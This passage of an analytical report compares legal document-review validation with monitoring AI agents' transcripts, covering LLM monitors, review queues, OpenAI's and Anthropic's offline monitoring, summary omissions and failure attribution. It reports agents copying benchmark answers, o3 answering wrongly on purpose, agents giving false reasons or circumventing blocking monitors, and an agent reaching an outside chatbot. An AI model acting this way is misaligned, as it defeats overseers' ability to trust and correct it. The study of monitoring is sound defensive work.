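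Keeling takes this as evidence that the AI can help an expert notice what he missed. He points out that the expert kept most of his original answers, which suggests the expert wasn't simply deferring to the AI. Cameron replies that nobody can tell whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert judged the disputed documents. He also objects that the test ran in only one direction. The researchers never checked whether the AI's reasons could persuade the expert to drop a document he had marked relevant.

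Cameron is right about the design, but his reverse test wouldn't be enough. In both directions, the researchers would show the expert only cases where he and the AI disagreed, along with the AI's argument. Any answer he changed, whether to relevant or irrelevant, would then match the AI's and make the AI look more accurate.

The ten changes may have had little to do with the AI's reasons. People judge borderline documents differently on different days, and the expert might have changed several answers just by rereading them. Roitblat and colleagues report that when new TREC assessors re-judged documents that earlier assessors had marked irrelevant, they marked 18% relevant. That figure is well above the 7% that this expert changed, though the two aren't directly comparable because the TREC sample was small and the second judgments came from different people. A useful experiment would have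 several experts reread disputed documents, some with the AI's real reasons, some with no reasons and some with plausible reasons for the wrong answer. If reasons for the wrong answer changed as many answers as the real ones, the expert's agreement with the AI would be very weak evidence that the AI was right.

Counting the ten documents as relevant would barely change the study's main result, raising the AI's recall from 64 of 73 (88%) to 74 of 83 (89%). They matter more because they cast doubt on the expert's judgments, which the study used to measure recall. If the expert's new answers are right, his blind review missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, and he might have missed others that the AI missed too. Cameron notes that by this count the expert's own recall was about the same as the AI's.

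Both sides agree on many points. Cameron calls the study serious work and accepts that AI can apply a complicated rule to a yes-or-no question. He objects to extending the result to summaries and chronologies, which the study didn't test and which have no answer key. Keeling says the study isn't a universal benchmark and that results depend on the data, the rules and the people in charge.

### Who stood to gain

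Most people who write about these tools also earn money from them. Relativity sells both products that Redgrave compared, so it could benefit whichever won, though the newer one gives it something new to sell. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises the study as independent but doesn't say who paid for it. Relativity's *Beyond the Bar* describes an earlier evaluation of the same tool, which Relativity worked on with Redgrave Data, a company that shares the law firm's name. Keeling works as discovery counsel and published his summary of the study on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant, but it also sells AI-assisted review.

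The coverage isn't independent either. eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026) recommends the study and discloses that Relativity sponsors the site. The law review article by Ahmadia and colleagues has five authors, three of whom work for Relativity. On the other side, the ACEDS article was written by an adviser to plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand stricter checks of what defendants hand over. Cameron has a forthcoming article on how to validate the AI work that he says the study did not test.

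The older studies had similar ties. Roitblat was at OrcaTec, which developed search software, and Cormack took part in the Waterloo effort that he and Grossman later assessed. Grossman runs a law and consulting firm in the field, as Grossman and Cormack (2021) disclose.

None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. The finding that Relativity's standard check gave a result of 100% when recall was 64% may be the most credible, because it helped its publishers least. The 88% figure deserves more caution until someone without a stake repeats the test on other documents. Pickens argued that the method of sampling and measurement matters more than the choice of tool, and Redgrave's own results support him. He made the argument in August at a discussion, summarised by Elevate (2026), of a study comparing generative AI with active learning.

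### From legal documents to agents' transcripts

Agents' records, like the documents in a large lawsuit, are text, are too numerous to read, and include a few that matter a great deal. Some of the lawyers' methods carry over almost unchanged. An organisation can keep a control set away from whoever tunes its monitor, sample from the whole collection, and have people judge the sample blind. Other parts of the method depend on features of legal documents that transcripts often lack.

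The most obvious difference is length. At 21.5 documents an hour, the Redgrave expert's sample of 1,000 would take about 47 hours to judge. Judging 1,000 transcripts at ten hours each, the shorter of the two lengths assumed earlier, would take him more than five working years. Organisations will be tempted to skip the blind sample, the part of the Redgrave study that exposed the false 100%.

They could instead judge smaller pieces. A reviewer applying the clinics' definition of a false reason needs the message to the budget agent and the search results before it, which might take ten minutes to read. But faults are rarer among smaller pieces. If 5% of transcripts contain one false message among 200, only one message in 4,000 is false, and a sample would have to be huge to include a few of them. It would be better to sample only the messages that ask for approval, which are few and easy to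 find.

Even without cutting up the records, serious faults in ordinary agent work are probably much rarer than relevant documents in a lawsuit. Keeling describes the opioid archive as a low-prevalence collection, but about 7% of its documents were relevant. If a monitor with the same error rates as the Redgrave AI tool read a million records, 1,000 of them faulty, it would catch about 880 of the faulty records and wrongly flag about 163,000 others, or roughly 185 false alarms for each fault it caught. A tool that a lawyer would consider excellent could therefore be useless to the clinics unless a second, stricter check sorted its flags.

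The procedures' stopping rules also fail when faulty records are rare. A control set of 1,000 random records would contain about one faulty record, too few to measure anything. In active learning, the manager might read a thousand records before finding the first faulty one, and she would find too few to ever see a clear drop in the rate. Made-up examples could help her start the search, but she couldn't use them to tell when it was finished.

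Legal review also assumes that a person can judge each document by itself. This is hard even with emails, as the expert's second thoughts suggest, but an email usually contains most of what the reader needs. Some faults by agents can also be recognised from a single passage, such as one where an agent writes that it will use a password it wasn't given permission to use. Other faults, like the one in the refrigerator purchase, appear only when someone compares two records, so showing the approval to more or better reviewers wouldn't help.

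Lawyers handle a simple version of this problem by treating an email and its attachments as a "family" and handing over the whole family if one part is relevant. An organisation could do the same with a purchase, grouping the instruction, the search results, the messages between agents, the approval and the payment. This works if the logs contain the identifiers needed to connect them. It also makes each item longer, which brings back the problem that cutting up the transcripts was meant to solve. The best compromise is probably to group only the steps a decision depended on, but someone has to work out which those were and could easily leave out a supplier that the agent never mentioned.

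The people who wrote the Verizon and opioid documents were mostly just doing their jobs. Some may have worded things carefully in case of trouble, as Blair and Maron found, but they couldn't adapt to software that would search their emails years later. An agent, however, can know while it is working that a monitor will read its transcript. If it wants to hide something, it can give an innocent reason for a harmful act or leave the reason out. We can learn almost nothing from the legal studies about recall when the writer is trying to deceive the monitor. A blind sample offers limited protection, because a false explanation that fools the monitor may fool the human reader too.

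Litigation also has a safeguard outside the software, because the other side wants to find gaps and can ask a judge to address them. In the insulin-pricing case mentioned earlier, the plaintiffs objected to the defendant's plan. The court thought the plan risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the wider sample. Roitblat and colleagues also point out that if a party fails to produce documents, the judge may tell the jury it can assume the missing material was unfavourable to that party.

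Inside an organisation, the managers who deploy the agents may also choose the monitor, check its results and report to the board. Finding a gap makes work for them and may embarrass them. They could assign people who don't answer to them to challenge the review, and give those people the right to draw their own samples and read the underlying records.

ACEDS lists gaps that an opposing party could use AI to look for, and most have a close equivalent in agents' records. The challengers could look for dates with unusually few transcripts, agents that appear in messages but have no transcripts of their own, and files that an agent mentions but nobody collected. They could also borrow the rule about missing evidence. If nobody can produce the transcript behind a 58,000-euro payment, the clinics could treat the payment as unapproved until the manager responsible explains it.

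## Checking every record with a language-model monitor

The lawyers' newest procedure, in which a language model applies written instructions to every document, also works on agents' transcripts. The Hugging Face investigators ran it twelve times, once for each behaviour they had described. Running it takes little human effort. Most of the work is defining the fault and measuring the monitor's mistakes beforehand, and dealing with the flagged records afterwards.

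### Building a monitor

UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this job. It can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Users write automatic checks called scanners. Some scanners only match text, such as the error message for a missing command. Others ask a language model a question about the transcript, so they count as monitors.

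Dubois and colleagues use Scout to illustrate their guide, and the clinics could follow the same steps to look for false reasons. The clinics would first decide how much of a transcript the monitor should read at a time. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts, because language models often overlook things in the middle of a long text. But each piece must be large enough to contain the whole fault, so the clinics would have to keep the search results in the same piece as the message to the budget agent.

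Next, the staff turn their definition of a false reason into instructions for the monitor, with examples of messages that count and messages that don't. They add any facts the transcript may lack, such as the 50,000-euro limit. If the monitor rates severity from 0 to 5, they define each number. Even then, models sometimes give most records the same few ratings.

The monitor should also explain what it found and cite the exact entries before it gives a rating. Dubois and colleagues warn that monitors sometimes report content that plainly isn't in the transcript, and they say that requiring citations makes this less common. Citations also save the reader time. A flag on the refrigerator purchase would cite the message about Birch and the row with Cole, and the purchasing manager could compare the two in a minute.

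The staff then try the monitor on ten transcripts, read its answers, correct the instructions and try again with more transcripts. Some problems show up immediately. In Dubois and colleagues' early attempts, the monitor sometimes continued the cybersecurity exercise it was supposed to be grading.

Once the monitor's answers look sensible, people label a control set like the lawyers', which Dubois and colleagues call a validation set. The set must include transcripts the monitor didn't flag. One careful person can label whether a tool call succeeded, but judging whether a message was misleading takes several people, because they will often disagree.

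When the monitor reads every record, many of its flags may be near-duplicates. If one buying agent makes the same false claim about delivery dates in 300 purchases, the staff will get 300 flags. Software can group flags that share an agent and a cited reason, so that a person reads only a few from each group. That person should pick some of them at random, because the same cited reason might hide a small overpayment in one purchase and fraud in another.

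### A monitor that looked for refusals

Dubois and colleagues tried these steps on their 1,247 cybersecurity transcripts after their word search for refusals failed. Their monitor classified transcripts by whether the agent earnestly tried the task, refused in part but still made meaningful progress, avoided the task without openly refusing, or refused persistently and never attempted it. The monitor read whole transcripts because an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

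One of the researchers labelled the validation set by hand. On 400 transcripts, the monitor scored 0.998 on the yes-or-no question of whether the agent had refused, and it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The 0.998 is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score that high is possible only if precision and recall are both above 99%. The comparison also showed that the definition had missed one behaviour. Some models had given up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that their computing environment was broken. The team added this behaviour to the category for avoiding the task and ran the monitor again.

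The result is impressive, but it is little evidence of how well monitors work in general. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, which is why the team thought one person's labels were enough. The guide names GPT-5 as the model it validated but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model achieved it. After changing the definition, the team tested the monitor against the same validation set, which is close to the mistake Pickens warned lawyers about.

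A set of 400 transcripts is also far too small to predict how a monitor would perform on a million records. Even if all 400 had been clean and the monitor had flagged none, by the rule of three its false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 false flags in a million clean records.

### What transcripts reveal that scores hide

Monitors are also useful when a test already has a score, because the score may be wrong or may leave out what people most need to know. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from many groups that test agents:

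- *Scores that were too high.* Some agents had to answer questions by researching them online. They found the test's own dataset, noted that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers.
- *Scores that were too low.* Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. On a different test, a scoring bug had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.
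- *Deliberate failure.* OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would lead to a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose.
- *Costly mistakes.* Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Their own study used the airline customer-service test mentioned earlier. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. The test has 50 tasks, and the study covered 13 models. Its main score was the share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five.

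Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare failed runs with the policy and the answer key, then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

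Those percentages mean that the average agent reliably solved 10.4 of the 50 tasks, including 10 of the 25 sound ones, so it reliably solved almost none of the flawed ones. Removing tasks that every agent fails will always raise the average, so the increase is only as convincing as the evidence that those tasks were flawed. That evidence is fairly good, because a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues identified.

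They then looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline that looked only at the scores would have missed this difference, though the factor of four is rough because there were so few tasks.

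### How often monitors are wrong

The airline study also provides a test of the monitors. This table shows how well each reviewer matched Kirgis and colleagues' own list of 25 flawed tasks.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 96% | 73% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 80% | 83% |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks (48%), and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine (36%). These were difficult cases in which an agent had already failed, so a monitor should do much better on routine records. But the study may overstate the models' recall, because the people who drew up the list started from the models' own suggestions.

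The monitor for refusals made almost no mistakes, and the most likely reason for the difference is how the faults were defined. Kirgis and colleagues wrote a careful five-step procedure for their monitors, but some steps still called for judgment, such as whether an agent had "reasonably" done what the customer wanted or whether a policy was ambiguous. Even the two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so a monitor couldn't have consistently matched both.

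This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the tests also used different transcripts and somewhat different models. A better test would run the same monitor on the same transcripts with a vague definition and then a precise one. Dubois and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere, with monitors performing better on explicit signs of cheating than on subtle ones. When a monitor does badly, its users should probably rewrite the definition before they pay for a better model.

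Researchers know less about the effect of transcript length. Dubois and colleagues list it as an open question, along with how much a monitor's answers vary when it reads the same records twice. The results of the refusal test and the airline test don't break down accuracy by transcript length.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that makes an unreliable agent can still be a competent monitor, because looking for one behaviour in a limited stretch of text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible for faults that appear in a single passage, but less reassuring for faults like the clinics', where the evidence may be many steps apart.

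Splitting a long transcript helps the monitor focus on each part, but it also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose software cuts a transcript of 2 million tokens into 50 pieces, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean pieces. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that a clean transcript is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With five pieces, it would be about 5%. An organisation therefore has to test its monitor on transcripts as long as those it will review, and count errors per transcript as well as per piece.

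### A queue of 10,000 flags

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce more flags than people can read. Suppose a company's agents leave 1,000,000 records a day, of which 100 are faulty. Its monitor catches 90% of the faulty records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Each day it produces:

- true flags: 100 × 90% = 90
- false flags: 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000
- total: about 10,090, of which 0.9% are true

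The company has ten people who can each read 40 flags a day, which allows about 12 minutes per flag. Together they read 400, or 4% of the queue. If they choose flags at random, they will see three or four of the day's 100 faults. The whole process therefore has less than 4% recall, even though the monitor alone has 90%. Almost 9,700 flags are still unread when the next day's flags arrive.

If the queue is limited to 400 flags and 90 of them are true, the monitor can wrongly flag at most 310 of the 999,900 clean records. That is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the original rate. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor meets this standard would take about 10,000 clean records with no false flags.

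Hiring enough people to read every flag would be very expensive, because it would take about 250. Raising the monitor's threshold costs nothing and shortens the queue immediately, but it discards some of the true flags. Sorting the flags by the monitor's rating is better if higher-rated flags are more likely to be true. The staff can check this by reading some flags from every rating level and comparing the share that are true.

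### Adding a second pass

A company can also put a second monitor between the first one and its staff. A cheap model reads every record and flags any that might be faulty, then a more capable and expensive model reads only the flagged records. Suppose each model catches 95% of the faults it sees, the cheap one wrongly flags 5% of clean records, and the expensive one wrongly flags 0.6% of the clean records it receives.

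| Pass | Records read | Faults passed on | Clean records passed on | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 1,000,000 | 95 | about 50,000 | 5 |
| Expensive monitor | about 50,100 | 90 | about 300 | 5 |

The staff now receive about 390 flags a day, few enough for them to read. If the cheap model costs 1 cent a record and the expensive one 20 cents, both passes together cost about 20,000 euros a day. Using the expensive model for every record would cost 200,000 euros a day.

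A fault reaches a person only if both monitors flag it, so their combined recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A third monitor with the same recall would lower it to 86%. Later steps can't recover records that the cheap monitor discards, so the company should set that monitor to flag even doubtful records and make the expensive one stricter.

The table probably understates how often the expensive monitor wrongly flags clean records. The clean records it receives are ones that another model wrongly flagged, and it will wrongly flag many of them too. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 0.6%, the staff would face about 2,600 flags and could read only 15% of them.

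In the airline study, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks, including six or seven of the 25 sound ones. If their false alarms had been independent, they would have shared only about four. The numbers are small, but a company that multiplies two models' error rates is likely to underestimate its review queue.

Based on the same figures, if a company used two monitors and flagged a task only when both agreed, recall would be about 90% and precision a little under 80%. If it flagged a task when either monitor did, it would catch at least 24 of the 25 flawed tasks, but 14 or 15 of its 39 flags would be false. Requiring agreement makes sense when people's time is the main constraint, while accepting either flag is better when a single miss could be disastrous.

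As with other discarded records, a random sample would reveal little about the faults the cheap monitor misses. Only five of the roughly 950,000 records it discards each day are faulty, so the staff would have to read about 430,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one faulty record.

### People who read mostly false alarms

A person may still dismiss a faulty record that both monitors pass on for review. If staff recognise 80% of the real faults they read, they will miss 18 of the 90 that reach them, almost twice as many as the two monitors missed combined.

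Experiments on visual search suggest that this gets worse when real faults are rare. People searching X-ray images of bags miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. They seem to do so partly because they stop looking sooner, and partly because they come to expect no weapon and want stronger evidence before reporting one.

Someone who read 40 flags a day from the queue of 10,000 would see a real fault about once every three working days. They could dismiss every flag unread and be right 99% of the time. After the second pass, about 23% of the flags are true, so the same person would see about nine real faults a day. Filtering out false alarms may therefore help people judge the remaining flags better, as well as giving them fewer to read.

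It isn't certain how far the X-ray findings apply to text. A flag that cites the exact entry removes most of the searching, so people have less opportunity to stop searching too soon. But in a case like the refrigerator purchase, a poor citation would leave the manager to look through sixty rows for a supplier the agent never mentioned. The tendency to want stronger evidence probably carries over better, because it comes from people's expectations rather than how they look at a picture. People do reject relevant text they have read, as the 24-person team in the opioid study did, although relevant documents were far more common in that study.

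Outsiders have tested the monitors at the companies that use them most, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who read the flags, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The report points to airport security as a model. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners notice them. A company could slip known faults into its reviewers' queue in the same way. The report cautions that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably look better than everyday performance.

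The wording of a flag could also affect how people judge it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a request for a human decision name the outcome at stake, ask a question answerable in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide for itself. This is meant to keep engineers from learning to ignore the messages. For the refrigerators, the message might read: "The buying agent said only Birch could deliver in time, but Cole also could, for 6,000 euros less. Should we cancel the order?"

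The monitor's recommendation is the riskiest part of this format. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it alone, but it is high enough to justify caution. A safer design would show the evidence first and the monitor's recommendation only after the person had answered.

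*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* specifies that the person who answers must also be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow the task or let the agent continue. If the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, a rejection may come too late. For example, if Birch has already shipped the refrigerators, the manager can still record that the reason was false, but she may not be able to get the money back.

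### How OpenAI and Anthropic organise the work

OpenAI and Anthropic both run monitors over their own agents' work. They are the only companies known to have published information about this kind of monitoring, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. GovAI calls the monitoring "offline" because the monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted. The monitors flag suspicious activity, and later filters may discard some of the flags. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

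OpenAI reports that its system monitored tens of millions of coding transcripts in the system's first five months. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many came from deliberate tests by OpenAI. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

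Anthropic's system has more stages between the monitor and the reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand on the company's main internal platform. Automated filters and AI-written summaries then reduce the roughly 100,000 weekly flags to about 50 for people to review. From these figures, they estimate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review at most about one in a million.

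OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months and Anthropic's 50 a week both work out to about seven cases a day for the companies' reviewers. The similarity may be a coincidence, but seven a day is also a convenient number for a small team. A company can make its queue as short as it likes by setting stricter filters, so a short queue is not evidence that its agents rarely misbehave.

Anthropic's filters remove about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags, so people see about 50 of the 100,000 flags raised each week. If 100 of the 100,000 were serious, people would see at most about half of them, even if the filters ranked the cases perfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

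Outsiders have mostly examined the earlier part of the process. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses what assessors working inside AI companies could check, notes that a METR pilot covered most of the questions about how much the monitors read and how accurate they are. It suggests that future assessors also examine the filters, the rules for passing flags to people, and how long flags wait in the queue. The assessors' findings could go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring.

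How quickly a problem is handled depends on people as well as monitors. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which an OpenAI agent used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That may be soon enough to learn from a mistake, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is causing harm.

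Some monitors can block an action before it happens. Pistillo and colleagues say that these generally stop only single actions, so an agent can keep looking for a way around the monitor. Stricter blocking would prevent more of these attempts but would probably slow the agents' ordinary work.

A serious incident would also produce many flags at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one with 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's usual rate of 50 a week, people would need almost two years to review them. A company would presumably assign more reviewers, but they would have to learn to judge the flags while the agents were still running.

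## Using AI to summarise records and reconstruct a decision

A person who receives a flag still has to find out what happened, usually without reading the whole transcript. An AI system can help by summarising the transcript, or by tracing one decision back to its causes.

Summaries are harder to test than flags. A flag is right or wrong, so people can check a sample and count the mistakes. A summary has no single correct version to check it against, as Cameron noted of legal chronologies, because two good summaries of the same transcript could share hardly a sentence. A summary's worst fault may also be an omission, which a reader can't see from the summary.

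### How a summary goes wrong

Suppose one of the clinics' new refrigerators gets too warm one night, and a maintenance agent deals with it. This is the invented log:

1. 02:10. The sensor in refrigerator 7 reports 11°C. The limit is 8°C.
2. 02:11. The agent looks up the clinics' rule. If vaccines spend more than 30 minutes above 8°C, it must lock them away and call the pharmacist.
3. 02:15. The agent restarts the cooling unit.
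4. 02:45. The sensor reports 8.9°C.
5. 02:55. The sensor reports 7.6°C.
6. 02:56. The agent releases the vaccines for use.
7. 02:57. The agent closes the alarm with a note: "Brief alarm, handled according to procedure. No stock affected."

Two AI systems summarise it:

> *Summary A.* Refrigerator 7 raised a temperature alarm at 02:10. The agent restarted the cooling unit, and the temperature returned to normal. The alarm was brief, the agent followed procedure, and no stock was affected.

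> *Summary B.* The agent restarted the cooling unit of refrigerator 7 within five minutes of an alarm and brought the temperature down from 11°C to 7.6°C. It checked the clinics' rule, called the pharmacist and released the vaccines. The temperature had been above 8°C for at least 35 minutes.

The agent broke the rule, because the vaccines had been too warm for at least 35 minutes. Summary A omits the rule and the 02:45 reading, and it presents the agent's closing note as fact. Summary B includes the 35 minutes, but its emphasis is wrong because it starts with the quick restart and leaves out that the agent should have locked the vaccines away. It also includes a made-up call to the pharmacist.

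*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that the software around many agents adds a reflective summary at the end of a task. This note is easy to reuse because it is short and already written, but a summary that copies it can match the record and still be misleading. A similar problem occurred in the Hugging Face investigation, where the AI-written summaries were often slanted in the attackers' favour.

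A reader can easily disprove the invented call by searching the log for it, but nothing in Summary A would prompt the reader to look for the 02:45 reading.

### What tests of summaries have found

AI reviewers have the same difficulty with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. They paired each flawed note with a clean version and recorded how often the model gave the flawed one a lower score. It did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, and guessing would give 50%. When the model saw one note at a time, as it would in practice, none of the eight methods reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. Asking a second model whether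 a summary is complete therefore gives little protection against omissions.

Asking for specific candidates seems to work better. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists the likeliest omissions from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries, and in 24 they both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. But they often disagreed about what mattered, with at least one confirming 141 of the 250 candidates and both confirming only 71. A summary has to leave most things out, so calling something an omission is partly a judgment about what the reader needs.

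Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, try to detect omissions without asking a model for its opinion. They change one fact in the source, keep the summary the same, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the summary. Changing the 02:45 reading to 7.9°C should make Summary B's mention of 35 minutes less probable but hardly affect the probability of Summary A. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission. On 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, this method gave a summary with an omission a more suspicious score than a complete one about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text did so 64% of the time.

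Much of that advantage may come from wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%. The method also works only if someone names the fact in advance, and the purchasing manager worries most about facts she doesn't know to ask about.

Invented claims are easier to detect than omissions, but they are still common. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, and unsupported claims were every model's most common fault. That seems to conflict with the audits of medical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, in which omissions were the most common fault. This may be partly because Williams scored the summaries with a model that judges whether a source supports a statement, a method better suited to finding invented claims than omissions.

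*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), an older test on book-length texts, also found that models often invented content. Summary sentences unrelated to any of the text's key facts were notably less faithful than the rest. If that holds for newer models, a short summary limited to the reader's question should contain fewer inventions than a long one with background and incidental detail.

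These studies used medical records, meetings and books. Agents' transcripts are probably harder to summarise, because they are often longer and the decisive entry may be one number in a tool's output.

### Summaries of summaries

An archive is too long for a model to read at once, so software splits it into pieces and has a model summarise each one. The model then summarises groups of those summaries, repeating this until one page is left. If each group contains ten summaries, four rounds of grouping reduce 10,000 summaries to one page.

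Suppose each layer keeps a decisive detail 90% of the time. The chance that the detail survives all four is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

If each of four layers of summaries kept 90% of the decisive details, about a third of those details would be missing from the final page. To keep 95% of them, each layer would have to keep about 98.7%.

The reading from refrigerator 7 could disappear gradually over successive summaries. The first might record that the temperature was above the limit for 35 minutes. A summary of that clinic's alarms for the week might record that one lasted more than half an hour. The next, covering all maintenance at the clinic, might mention "several refrigerator alarms, all resolved". The director's page would wrongly state that there were no major equipment problems, even though each summary was a reasonable shortening of the one before.

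The 90% is an assumption, and the real figure would vary between details. A detail is especially easy to lose when it matters only in combination with another. For example, if the two halves of a split order go into different groups, no later layer can connect them, because each group's summary will describe a routine purchase.

Software can reduce the loss by using fewer layers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a paper on merging passages of text for a language model, warns that every merge risks inventing or losing information. Merging 1,024 passages one after another puts the first passage through 1,023 merges. Merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, puts each passage through only ten. Larger groups need even fewer layers, but the model then has to leave out more at each layer.

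Summarising in layers can also make inventions worse, because a later summary treats an invented statement in an earlier one as fact. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, reduced this problem by giving the model relevant passages from the original document as it merged the summaries. On legal and narrative texts, this consistently worked better than merging the summaries alone. An organisation could do the same by linking every sentence in a summary to the records behind it. The links would help later layers correct errors in earlier summaries, but details omitted from a summary would have no links to their source.

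### Working backwards from one decision

People often need an explanation of one decision, not a summary of the whole archive. If a nurse finds that the vaccines from refrigerator 7 were in use the next morning, she wants to know why the agent released them. A reviewer can start from the release, find the entries the agent relied on, then find what those entries relied on, and ignore almost everything else.

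The number of records still grows quickly. If every step has b inputs and the reviewer goes back d steps, the total is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ. For five steps:

- four inputs each: 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 records
- two inputs each: 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 records

At ten minutes a record, reading them would take about 228 hours or about 10 hours. The totals would often be lower in practice because the same record, such as a standing instruction, can be an input to many steps. But a language model usually takes in the whole earlier conversation before it acts, so almost everything in the transcript is technically an input, and a reviewer who counts only four has judged that the rest didn't matter.

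Most of the work is therefore deciding which links to drop. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a link between two steps only if one came before the other, the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and the earlier one was enough to plausibly bring it about. A language model judges the last two conditions.

This rule removes many coincidences, but taken literally it can also remove real causes. Suppose two agents had each told the budget agent that only Birch could deliver in time. The budget agent would have approved the purchase after either message, so the rule would drop both because neither was necessary. The rule would also drop two causes that only worked together, because neither was enough alone. For example, an invoice for the wrong amount might go through because one agent mistyped it and another skipped a check.

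Pruning mistakes compound, as omissions do in layered summaries. If a reviewer keeps the right link 90% of the time at each of five steps, the chance of reaching the original cause is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

A backward search can also miss information that an agent ignored. Searching back from the buying agent's message about Birch leads to the supplier table, but not to Cole's row in it.

### Finding the agent and the step

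*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of whether a language model can do this kind of tracing. The benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer difficult research questions. For each failure, a model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led the team to succeed.

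Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. Many runs contained several mistakes, so the experts had to judge which one had caused the task to fail.

The model named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading the log one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but found the right one 14.2% of the time. On average, the model found fewer decisive steps by reading the whole log than it would have by guessing at random.

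Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first maps which steps in the log reused earlier work. The model then works backwards from a suspicious step, and moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there. The table compares results when the model isn't given the right answer to the agents' task. The short logs have at most ten steps, and the long ones have up to 130.

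| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
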